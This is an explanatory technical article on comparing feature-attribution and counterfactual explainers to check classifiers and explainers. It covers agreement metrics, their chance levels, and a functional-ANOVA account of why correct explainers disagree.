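# Comparing several explanation methods to check a classifier and its explainers

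## Explainers, classifiers and the reasoning behind comparing them

A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as a photograph to "cat" or "dog", or a loan application to "grant" or "refuse". Most modern classifiers have too many internal parameters for anyone to read the reasons for a decision directly from them. Researchers have therefore built explainers, methods that take a trained model and one of its predictions and return an explanation, usually a statement of which parts of the input led to that prediction. By running several explainers on the same predictions and comparing the results, researchers can look for errors in both the explanations and the model itself.

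Suppose a bank's classifier estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. Its average output is 0.60, and the bank lends at 0.50 or above. One applicant with an income of £30,000 scores 0.38, so the bank refuses the loan. An explainer might assign −0.15 to income, −0.10 to existing debt, +0.05 to years in the current job and −0.02 to postcode. This explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a signed score for its part in the prediction. Here the scores add up to the difference between 0.60 and 0.38, though not every explainer guarantees this. The top-k features are the k features with the largest scores, ignoring sign, so for k = 2 they are income and debt.

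If another explainer ranked postcode first for the same applicant and classifier, somebody at the bank would have to work out what the disagreement meant. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) report such a disagreement in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, where they ran four explainers on a single diabetes prediction from a neural network. SHAP gave body mass index a negative score, as evidence against diabetes, while Integrated Gradients gave it a positive one.

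### How the common explainers work

The simplest explainer is the gradient, the partial derivative of the class score with respect to each input. It measures how fast the score would change if that input changed slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied it to image classifiers, producing a map with a value for every pixel. A gradient can be zero even for an important feature. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x alone accounts for the rise from 0 to 1.

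Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, because in a linear model a feature adds exactly its weight times its value to the score. A feature whose value is zero therefore always scores zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black is coded as 0, the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Their explainer, also called SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the input, computes the gradient for each copy and averages the results. They average because the derivatives of a deep network can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person.

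Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, starts from a baseline input that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input, accumulating gradients on the way. For an input x, a baseline x′ and a classifier output F, the score of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. For the function above, with a baseline of 0, x receives the full score of 1.

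Grad-CAM is an explainer for convolutional networks, image models whose layers hold grids of pattern detectors, called feature maps. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) weight each feature map in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, add up the weighted maps and discard negative values. The result is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells for two of the networks they used.

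Other explainers alter the input and record how the output changes. Each needs a masking rule, which specifies how to simulate a feature's absence. Occlusion moves a grey square across an image and records the class probability at each position. In an example from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covering a dog's face lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the classifier's label became "tennis ball" as long as the ball in the picture stayed visible.

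*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, which makes many copies of the input with random words or image patches switched off, runs the classifier on them, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes a version that adds features one at a time, records how the expected prediction changes as each one is added, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. The averaging matters when features interact, meaning that an effect on the prediction depends on two or more features jointly, because a feature's contribution then depends on which features have already been added.

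A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have altered the decision, without giving any scores. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refused an applicant a loan because their income was £30,000, but would have lent at £45,000. One refusal can have several counterfactuals, since different changes might each have reversed it.

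### Faithful explanations and sound classifiers

Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation describes what the model does, whether or not the model is right. Soundness here is a property of the classifier. A sound classifier bases its predictions on evidence relevant to the task rather than on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses "soundness" differently, to mean the faithfulness of an explanation.

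A faithful explanation of a bad classifier looks wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The training data support this explanation, though it could be mistaken for an error by the explainer. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

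An unfaithful explanation can also look right. Smilkov and colleagues warn that multiplying a gradient by the input may copy a sharp edge from the photograph into the map even where the gradients contain no edge. A viewer who sees the object's outline may then conclude without evidence that the classifier responded to it.

So a person with only one explanation cannot tell whether a fault lies in the model or the explainer. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish a faulty model from a faulty attribution method, so they turned to axioms. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with human inspection in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations. They find that judging by visual plausibility leads to the right conclusion in only one of the four combinations of correct or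 flawed model with correct or flawed explainer.

Comparing explainers requires a narrow definition of "faulty". An explainer is faulty if its output is wrong about the model by the explainer's own definition. For example, a gradient explainer that returns zero where the model's output is flat is not faulty, because the gradient is defined as the local rate of change. It would be faulty if it returned any other number there.

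### Four cases

Comparing explainers adds a second piece of information. In the example of the refused applicant, we treat income as proper evidence and postcode as a shortcut. We examine one explainer and assume for now that the others are faithful.

| Classifier | Explainer under examination | Its top feature | Top feature from the others | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Faithful | Income | Income | Agreement on proper evidence |
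| Unsound | Faithful | Postcode | Postcode | Agreement on a shortcut |
| Sound | Faulty | Could be anything, such as postcode | Income | One explainer differs; the rest pick out proper evidence |
| Unsound | Faulty | Could be anything, such as income | Postcode | One explainer differs; the rest pick out a shortcut |

If an explainer ranks postcode highest, its output alone doesn't show whether it is faithfully explaining an unsound classifier or wrongly explaining a sound one. Comparing it with other explainers helps distinguish the two cases. Explainers with unrelated faults would seldom choose the same wrong feature, so if they agree on postcode, the problem is probably in the classifier. If only one explainer ranks postcode highest and all the others choose income, that explainer is probably faulty.

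The inference about the odd one out depends on the others being right. Suppose four explainers rank postcode first and a fifth ranks income first. The classifier may be unsound and the fifth explainer faulty, or the classifier may be sound, the fifth explainer faithful, and the other four may share a flaw. The outputs are identical in both cases, so counting how many explainers agree can't distinguish them. Even if every explainer picked income, they could share a flaw that hides the classifier's reliance on postcode.

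Only knowledge from outside the comparison settles such cases. The best kind is a known answer, an attribution (or part of one) that is certain because the model or data was built to guarantee it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built such data and found two of the patterns in the table. They put a small grey patch in a corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network was 99.6% accurate in training and 55% accurate in the test. LIME and the gradient both marked the patch as the reason the network mistook a 7 for a 3, so the two explainers agreed on a shortcut.

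Their other dataset joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements from breast cancer cases. Here the explainers parted ways. The gradient gave large scores to the flower measurements, and LIME found a single important feature, from the cancer data. With two explainers there is no majority, and a person who took cancer diagnosis for the real task would probably have sided with LIME. Accuracy decided the matter: it fell from 92% to 81% when Ross and colleagues removed the four flower measurements from the test set, so the classifier did depend on them. (An accuracy of 81% without them suggests that the cancer features counted too. LIME's error lay in what it left out.)

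### What the check takes for granted

Disagreement between explainers is evidence of a fault only if they measure the same thing, and often they do not. If an applicant's income is already well past the point where more would help, a gradient gives income a score near zero, while SHAP may give it a large positive score, and both are correct. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simpler example, the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), where the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole rise to x₁ because it is the smaller value all along the straight path from baseline to input. Shapley averaging gives each variable ½, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0 and whichever is raised second gets the full credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

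Explanations with the same name can answer different questions. Lundberg and Lee proved that, under three conditions, only one set of additive scores is possible. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that this proof assumes a fixed value function, the rule for what the model's output counts as when only some of the features are present. Two programs that both compute SHAP scores can therefore disagree without either being wrong if they use different value functions. A counterfactual answers a question that differs even more. Wachter and colleagues caution that a counterfactual which leaves a person's race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the things the decision depends on. Likewise, a counterfactual about income does not contradict an attribution that ranks postcode first.

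Agreement between explainers is useful evidence only if they don't share the same errors. If three explainers each err independently on one prediction in five, all three err together on fewer than one in a hundred (0.2³ = 0.008). If their errors have a common cause, the figure can be as high as one in five. Common causes are easy to find. SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input all process the same derivatives. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP all run the classifier on artificial inputs, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that a score may drop only because no such input appeared in training. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that switching off patches of an image cannot explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the label depends on no particular patch. The same should be true of any explainer that returns regions, so three heat maps could agree closely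 and all fail to show that the model relies on the sepia tone.

The check also needs a person who can judge which features are proper evidence. This is sometimes easy, as when Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses and Grad-CAM showed that it used faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. It is harder to judge whether a leaf under a butterfly is a shortcut or a reasonable clue to the species, or whether a bank's postcode data partly reflects real differences in local employment. Ross and colleagues cite a hospital model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. Seeing the mistake required medical knowledge, and explaining it required knowing that the hospital had given patients with asthma better care.

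People may also be poor at this judgement when nothing prompts them. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and Liccardi, 2020), participants failed to identify defective models from attributions and relied mainly on the models' predictions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the opposite hazard, confirmation bias, in which a person approves an explanation because it matches what a human would have looked at, without checking whether the model used it. Comparing explainers solves neither problem, because it shows which features the explainers have in common but still leaves a person to judge those features.

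### Two senses of "contrastive", and where the check came from

This kind of check is contrastive because it compares explainers on the same prediction. A contrastive explanation instead answers the question "why this class and not that one?", and a single explainer can provide it. Philosophers had the idea first; Wachter and colleagues cite Peter Lipton's 1990 essay "Contrastive Explanation". *CLIMAX* (2023) is an example from machine learning. *Why Does My Model Fail?* (2019) applies the idea to sales forecasts, to find what distinguishes badly wrong forecasts from acceptable ones. LIME's ordinary explanations were of little use for this because advertising cost was among the top five features for 18.8% of the bad forecasts and 18.7% of the acceptable ones.

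Researchers first compared explainers to vouch for new ones. In 2013, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* used occlusion to validate its other visualizations of what a network had learned. Selvaraju and colleagues later used occlusion maps as the reference for faithfulness. Over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM's maps had a rank correlation of 0.254 with the occlusion maps, compared with 0.168 to 0.220 for three earlier methods, so they concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful to the model. All of these correlations are low, and even a high one would have shown faithfulness only to the extent that occlusion was itself faithful.

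Ross and colleagues also recommended gradients partly because they matched LIME. On toy images of 5 by 5 pixels, where a classifier could succeed by either of two rules, both explainers marked the corner pixels. From this agreement, Ross and colleagues concluded both that the explainers worked and that the classifier had learned the corner rule. The inference was fair because they had designed the images so that only the corners and three pixels in the top row carried information about the class, but nobody has such a guarantee for a bank's classifier.

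By 2022, researchers were focusing less on agreement as a point in an explainer's favor and more on disagreement as a problem. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, after interviewing data scientists who routinely ran several explainers on one prediction. They also proposed six measures of how far two explanations agree.

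## How agreement between explanations is measured

Krishna and colleagues took their six measures from interviews in which they asked 25 data scientists what counts as a disagreement between two explanations. The interviewees said that two explanations disagree when they have different top features, rank those features in a different order, give them opposite signs, or reverse the order of two features the interviewees cared about, such as salary and credit score. They did not count a difference in scores as a disagreement, and 24 of the 25 thought that scores from different explainers are not directly comparable.

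Explanation methods measure different quantities, so their scores can differ without either being wrong. LIME's scores are the coefficients of a local linear model, SHAP's are shares of the gap between the prediction being explained and an average one, and a gradient is the output's rate of change per unit of input. Where a model's output has levelled off, a gradient near 0 and a large Integrated Gradients score can both be correct.

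Most measures therefore discard the sizes of the scores and keep only their ranks and signs. The ranks can still depend on the units of the inputs. A gradient with respect to income is a thousand times larger if the bank records income in thousands of pounds instead of pounds, and that can move income up the ranking.

### Comparing the top features

Suppose explainers A and B give these scores for one loan applicant. The ranks ignore sign.

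| Feature | Score from A | Rank in A | Score from B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Debt | −0.30 | 2 | −0.40 | 1 |
| Age | 0.10 | 3 | −0.15 | 4 |
| Tenure | 0.05 | 4 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Region | 0.02 | 5 | 0.30 | 2 |

Write T_A and T_B for the two sets of top-k features. Four of the six measures count features that appear in both sets, under increasingly strict conditions:

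- Feature agreement = |T_A ∩ T_B| / k
- Sign agreement = |{s in T_A ∩ T_B with sign_A(s) = sign_B(s)}| / k
- Rank agreement = |{s in T_A ∩ T_B with rank_A(s) = rank_B(s)}| / k
- Signed rank agreement = |{s in T_A ∩ T_B with the same sign and the same rank}| / k

With k = 3, T_A is {income, debt, age} and T_B is {debt, region, income}. They share income and debt, so feature agreement is 2/3. Both explainers give income a positive score and debt a negative one, so sign agreement is also 2/3. Neither feature has the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement and signed rank agreement are both 0. The explainers give opposite signs to age, but this doesn't affect sign agreement because age is fourth in B, outside the top three.

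Some researchers use the Jaccard index instead of feature agreement. It divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either set, so the same pair of explanations that scores 0.67 on feature agreement scores 2/4 = 0.5 on the Jaccard index. *MCIR* (2026), which proposes an explainer for data with dependent features, subtracts the index from 1 to get a disagreement score.

### Comparing whole rankings

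The other two of the six measures work on a set F of features that the user chooses, which may be all of them. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient. For d features without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ (rank_A − rank_B)² / (d(d² − 1)).

The squared rank differences in the example are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 9, which sum to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/120 = 0.2. The coefficient ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

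Pairwise rank agreement is the fraction of feature pairs that both explainers put in the same order. Five features make ten pairs. A and B order four of these pairs differently (income and debt, and region with each of income, age and tenure), so they agree on six and score 0.6.

Kendall's tau uses the same count. It is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, here (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. Without ties, it equals twice the pairwise rank agreement minus 1, so the two measures differ only in scale. Ties often occur, for instance when an explainer gives many features a score of exactly zero, and a variant called tau-b corrects for them. *MCIR* converts tau-b to a measure of disagreement, (1 − τ_b)/2, which would be 0.4 here.

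Spearman's coefficient and Kendall's tau treat a swap at the top of the list like a swap at the bottom. Mitra and Gilpin (2023), in *A novel post-hoc explanation comparison metric and applications*, argue that users care more about the top, and they propose the Shreyan distance. Number the features 1 to d in A's order, and let r(n) be the number of the feature that B puts in place n. Then

D = Σ (d − n + 1) · |n − r(n)| / d², and the Shreyan distance = 1 − D / D_max,

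where D_max is the largest possible value of D, 1.6 for five features. Despite its name it is a similarity, and identical orders score 1. Swapping the last two of five features gives 0.925 and swapping the first two gives 0.775. For A and B, r is (2, 5, 1, 3, 4), D is 1.04 and the result is 0.35. If B's order supplies the numbering instead, the result is 0.45. A user therefore has to say which explainer served as the reference, or average the two directions.

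Rank-biased overlap also gives more weight to the top of the list, and it is symmetric. It takes the overlap between two lists' top one, top two, top three and so on, and averages these overlaps with weights that shrink down the list. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare repeated runs of one explainer. With that paper's weights, A and B score 0.65.

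### What chance alone would give

A feature agreement of 2/3 can be close to what two unrelated explainers would score by chance. If B's top k features are drawn at random from all d, each of A's top k features has a probability k/d of being among them, so the expected agreement is k/d. For three features out of five, that is 0.6. Two random sets of this size share at least two features 70% of the time, so a score of 2/3 on one applicant is almost no evidence that A and B have anything in common.

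Chance levels for the other measures can be calculated similarly. For rank agreement, B puts the same feature as A in any given place with probability 1/d, so the average is 1/d for any k. If each sign is independently positive or negative with equal probability, the two measures that also check signs have half the chance level of the corresponding measures that don't.

| Measure | A and B, k = 3 of 5 | Chance, k = 3 of 5 | Chance, k = 5 of 7 |
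|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Sign agreement | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Spearman's coefficient | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shreyan distance | 0.35 or 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The last column matters because Krishna and colleagues used k = 5 in a much-cited experiment on COMPAS, a dataset that describes criminal defendants by seven features. Two sets of five drawn from seven features must share at least three, so feature agreement on a single prediction can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Random sets score 0.6 or 0.8 about 95% of the time. An average of 0.75 over the test set would be barely above the 0.71 expected by chance, though it would look like agreement on three quarters of the top features.

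Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance agreement, makes such figures comparable. It is (observed − expected)/(1 − expected), so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) applies it to the predictions of two image models, but the formula works equally well for top-k sets. On COMPAS, 0.75 becomes 0.13 and 0.8 becomes 0.30. Krishna and colleagues also tested a classifier of news text with k = 11, about a quarter of the words in an average sentence, so chance agreement is about 0.25. They reported a feature agreement of 0.61 for one pair of explainers on that task, which becomes 0.48 after correction, whereas 0.61 on COMPAS would be worse than chance.

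Chance also affects comparisons between measures. Krishna and colleagues observed that feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement on COMPAS were somewhat higher than the other measures, but random explanations would produce the same pattern. Chance doesn't explain their other observation, that rank agreement fell as they raised k. The chance level of rank agreement doesn't depend on k, so the explainers must have matched better at the top ranks than at lower ones.

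Random sets are a weak baseline, because two explainers could beat it by favouring the same few features for every applicant. A stricter baseline would pair A's explanation of one applicant with B's explanation of another. For repeated runs of SHAP, Hwang and colleagues instead shuffled a single ranking by varying amounts and measured the distances between the shuffled copies. With a neural network trained on credit data, 49% of their pairs of runs differed in the top three features by more than the lowest value this procedure gave. The straight-line distance between the raw scores exceeded its baseline in roughly 0% of pairs. They attribute the contrast to features with nearly equal scores, which swap ranks when the scores change slightly. Part of it may also come from the choice of baselines, since the one for raw scores was the typical distance between two random allocations of a fixed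 total, which is easier to stay under.

### Pixels, patches and superpixels

Every measure so far requires both explainers to score the same features, but explainers for images often score different units. Gradient explainers score single pixels, occlusion scores square patches, and LIME usually scores superpixels, which are irregular regions of similar color or texture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises against comparing scores across such units unless the researcher states how one maps onto the other.

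The choice of unit can determine whether two explanations agree. Suppose one explainer highlights two pixels of a dog's ear and another highlights the two pixels beside them. Their feature agreement is 0 on pixels and 1 on patches that cover the whole ear. The right unit depends on the purpose. Patches are enough to check whether the classifier used the dog or the grass, but finding a watermark a few pixels wide may require comparing individual pixels.

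Krishna and colleagues considered the top-k measures meaningless for pixels. They compared LIME and SHAP on superpixels, and gradient explainers by rank correlation over all pixels. The correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, and they suggested that granularity could explain such gaps. It may, but the two comparisons also used different explainers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of granularity from that of the explainers.

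Converting pixel scores to region scores involves further choices. Summing the scores favours large regions and lets positive and negative scores cancel, whereas averaging favours small regions with one high-scoring spot. Explainers that mask patches already use the patch as their unit. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, notes that occlusion's attributions change with its settings. Two occlusion maps with different patch sizes can therefore disagree even though the explainer is nominally the same.

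Chance levels are also harder to determine for images. The k/d rule assumes that a feature's position doesn't affect whether it is in the top set, but heat maps highlight clusters of neighboring pixels, and photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. Two maps that both highlight the center will overlap far more than random sets of pixels would, even if neither map has much to do with the classifier.

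### Counterfactuals and mixed types of explanation

*Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* (Pirie, 2025) measures disagreement between counterfactuals, which have no scores to rank, by comparing the changes they recommend. It compares the direction of each change (whether a feature should go up, go down or stay the same) and its size (how far the feature should move from its present value).

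Suppose one counterfactual raises the refused applicant's income from £30,000 to £45,000, and another raises it to £35,000 and reduces their debt by £4,000. The directions match on four of the five features (income and the three that neither counterfactual changes), so the score is 0.8. If we count only the two features that at least one counterfactual changes, the directions match on one, so the score is 0.5. With hundreds of features, counting all of them would show near-perfect agreement between any two counterfactuals that each change only a few.

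Comparing the sizes of recommended changes also requires choosing a scale for each feature. The two recommendations differ by £10,000 on income and £4,000 on debt, so income counts for more if the differences are added in pounds. But if incomes in the bank's data typically vary by £20,000 and debts by £2,000, dividing by those amounts gives 0.5 for income and 2 for debt, so debt counts for more. Age and region aren't measured in pounds. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) identifies this lack of a common scale as a central difficulty in searching for counterfactuals, and the same difficulty arises in comparing them.

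Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, point out that a valid counterfactual is always correct in the sense that making the recommended changes alters the decision. Two counterfactuals can therefore disagree completely without either explainer being faulty. They also list the usual scores for a single counterfactual, such as the number of features it changes and its total distance from the applicant. These scores don't measure whether two counterfactuals agree. For example, "raise your income" and "reduce your debt" each change one feature, but the features are different.

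Comparing a counterfactual with an attribution requires a common format, and the simplest is a set of features. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), which examines models that decide whether two records describe the same thing, measures the overlap between the features a counterfactual changes and the top features of an attribution. A counterfactual that changes only income matches explainer A's top feature but not B's. With k = 3, income is in both top sets, but a feature chosen at random would be too 40% of the time, since the sets share two of the five features.

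*Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (2023) assigns importance values to the features that a counterfactual changes, whichever algorithm produced the counterfactual. Features that the counterfactual leaves unchanged receive no value, although they may have mattered to the decision. The reverse conversion, from importance values to a set of features, loses the values' signs and sizes.

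Even explanations that look alike can differ in meaning. *XALIGN* (2026) compares attributions with counts of how often a feature appears in a model's decision rules. Both resemble importance scores, but a count reflects how much the model uses a feature to separate the classes in general, while an attribution reflects how far the feature moved one prediction. Brughmans and colleagues make a similar distinction between counterfactuals, which explain decisions, and attributions, which explain scores. When Pirie set out to reconcile these two types in 2025, the first step was still to develop a suitable measure of agreement between them.

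### Thresholds and normalization

Whether explainers A and B agree better than chance depends on the threshold k. For k = 1 to 5, their feature agreement is 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.75 and 1, while the levels expected by chance are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Agreement is slightly better than chance at k = 2 and k = 3, worse at k = 1 and k = 4, and necessarily 1 at k = 5. Someone who chose k after seeing the scores could therefore report either result.

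Comparing the full scores avoids the need for a threshold. A "soft" version of the Jaccard index takes the smaller of the two absolute scores for each feature, adds these up, and divides by the sum of the larger ones. For A and B this gives 0.63/1.40 = 0.45. However, this index depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all of B's scores by ten would lower it to 0.09 without changing the features' relative importance. Dividing each explanation by the sum of its absolute scores removes this dependence and gives 0.46 in both cases.

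Other kinds of normalization distort the comparison. One rescales each explanation so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Debt has the strongest negative score in both explanations, so it drops from second place in A and first place in B to last place in both, and Spearman's coefficient rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Dropping negative scores, as Grad-CAM does, would remove debt altogether.

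Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *Unpacking the Evaluators*, measured the effect of such settings on image classifiers. They compared heat maps with reference answers rather than with each other. The references marked the object or lesion in each image in four formats: its full region, its boundary, a box around it, or a single point. For each of four explainers, they ranked the formats by how well the heat maps matched them, once with soft measures and once with "hard" measures that keep only the top 10% of pixels.

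Kendall's tau between the two rankings would have been 1 if the choice between soft and hard had made no difference. It averaged 0.67 on synthetic two-dimensional images, 0.42 on both synthetic three-dimensional images and brain scans, and −0.17 on chest scans, where the best-matching format changed for three of the four explainers. With only four items in each ranking, swapping two neighbours lowers tau from 1 to 0.67, but the negative average on chest scans means that more pairs of formats changed order than kept it.

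Karagoz and colleagues also varied the cutoff from the top 1% of pixels to all of them. Checking whether the brightest pixel lay inside the reference gave stable results. Overlap measures were moderately sensitive to the cutoff, and a measure of the distance between the two shapes was the most sensitive. The same should hold, perhaps more strongly, when a second heat map replaces the reference, because both shapes then depend on the cutoff.

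An overlap and a distance have no common scale, so each measure's results were converted to z-scores, the number of standard deviations above or below that measure's average. A z-score shows only how a result compares with the others in the same batch, not whether any of them is good. Adding one poor explainer to the batch would improve the scores of the rest.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

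Before choosing a measure, one should check that the two explanations are comparable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes confirming that both explainers use the same model output and features, comparing their baselines and masking rules, estimating each one's sampling error by running it with a larger sampling budget, and reporting a disagreement only if it remains when all of these match.

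If the bank sends refused applicants a letter with three reasons, feature agreement at k = 3 is suitable, but sign agreement is better if the letter also states whether each reason counted for or against the applicant. Spearman's coefficient and Kendall's tau are convenient for finding which explainers behave alike over many predictions, because neither needs a threshold and both average zero for random rankings. However, they give features that hardly matter as much weight as important ones. If A's score for region rose from 0.02 to 0.06, region would overtake tenure and Spearman's coefficient would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. Rank-biased overlap and the Shreyan distance reduce this effect.

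Looking at the suspect feature is a better way to find a shortcut than looking at any score for the whole list. Suppose the bank worries that its classifier relies on region. A ranks region last and B ranks it second, but a feature agreement of 2/3 does not show this difference. Pairwise rank agreement can isolate it because Krishna and colleagues let the user choose the set F. The explainers score 1 with F = {debt, age, tenure} and 0 with F = {income, region}.

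## The theory of why accurate explainers disagree

Two explainers can both describe the model accurately and still score badly on all of these measures. We can see how by writing the model's output as a sum of separate effects, which statisticians call a functional decomposition or functional ANOVA.

### A model as a sum of effects

For a model F with d features, the decomposition is

F(x) = f_∅ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + …

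The constant f_∅ is the average output, or the output at a baseline. Each f_i is the effect of one feature, and each f_ij is the joint effect of two features beyond their separate effects. The sum continues up to a term that involves all d features. If every term with two or more features is zero, the model is additive.

Computing the terms requires F_S(x), the output when only the features in a set S are present. Each term is what remains of F_S after subtracting all the smaller terms inside it:

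f_S(x) = F_S(x) − Σ f_T(x), summed over every T strictly inside S.

For two features, f₁₂ = F₁₂ − f₁ − f₂ − f_∅.

The model alone doesn't settle what F_S is, because it can only run on a full set of inputs. Somebody has to choose a masking rule. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, distinguish three:

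- Baseline masking sets each absent feature to a fixed value b, so F_S(x) = F(x_S, b_−S).
- Marginal masking averages over the values that the absent features take in the whole dataset, so F_S(x) = E[F(x_S, X_−S)].
- Conditional masking averages only over cases that match x on the features in S, so F_S(x) = E[F(X) | X_S = x_S].

Suppose the bank masks postcode for an applicant who earns £30,000. Baseline masking replaces the postcode with one fixed value, marginal masking draws postcodes from all applicants, and conditional masking draws them from applicants who resemble this one in income and the other unmasked features.

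Explainers also differ in how much of an interaction they credit to each feature involved:

- A pure effect, F_i(x) − f_∅, is the change from adding feature i when all the others are absent. It contains f_i and no interactions.
- A full effect, F(x) − F_−i(x), is the change from removing feature i when all the others are present. It contains f_i and the whole of every interaction that involves i.
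- A partial effect is the Shapley value. It contains f_i and an equal share, 1/|S|, of every interaction f_S that involves i.

Occlusion covers one patch of an otherwise intact image, so it gives full effects. SHAP gives partial effects and has versions for all three masking rules.

### One prediction with several correct answers

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, illustrate both choices with the model

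f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄.

X₁ is standard normal, X₂ and X₃ are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and X₄ is normal with mean X₃ and variance 1. X₁ and X₂ interact but are independent, while X₃ and X₄ are correlated but do not interact. In the example prediction, all four features equal 1 and the output is 6. The average output is 0.

Under marginal masking, the pure effect of X₁ is 0, because when X₁ is the only feature present, X₂ averages to zero and so does the product 3X₁X₂. The full effect is 3, because removing X₁ when all the other features are present lowers the output from 6 to 3. The Shapley value is 1.5, because it splits the interaction equally between X₁ and X₂.

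The value of X₄ alone depends on the masking rule. Under marginal masking, X₃ averages to zero, so the value is 2. Under conditional masking, observing X₄ = 1 raises the probability that X₃ = +1 from 0.5 to 0.88 and the expected value of X₃ from 0 to tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, so the value is 2.76.

The rest of the table uses the same definitions to match each combination with an explainer, after subtracting the average output where necessary. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction as one feature varies, and an M plot does the same with conditional averages. An ICE curve shows how a single case's prediction varies with one feature, and PredDiff removes one feature and averages over its likely values given the other features.

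| Masking | Credit for interactions | Explainer | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | None | Partial dependence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Marginal | Equal share | Marginal SHAP | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Marginal | All | ICE | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Conditional | None | M plot | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.76 |
| Conditional | Equal share | Conditional SHAP | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| Conditional | All | PredDiff | 3 | 3 | 0.24 | 0 |

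Every number is correct. The zero for X₄ in the last row arises because X₃ = 1 already makes 1 the expected value of X₄, so learning that X₄ is 1 changes nothing. (Herbinger and colleagues print 2x₄ + E[X₃ | x₄] for this cell, which would be 2.76, but their definition of a full effect yields 2x₄ − 2x₃.)

The top feature is X₄ in two rows, X₃ in two others, and X₁ and X₂ tied in the remaining two. The two versions of SHAP rank the features in opposite orders, so their Spearman coefficient is −1, although both sets of scores add up to 6.

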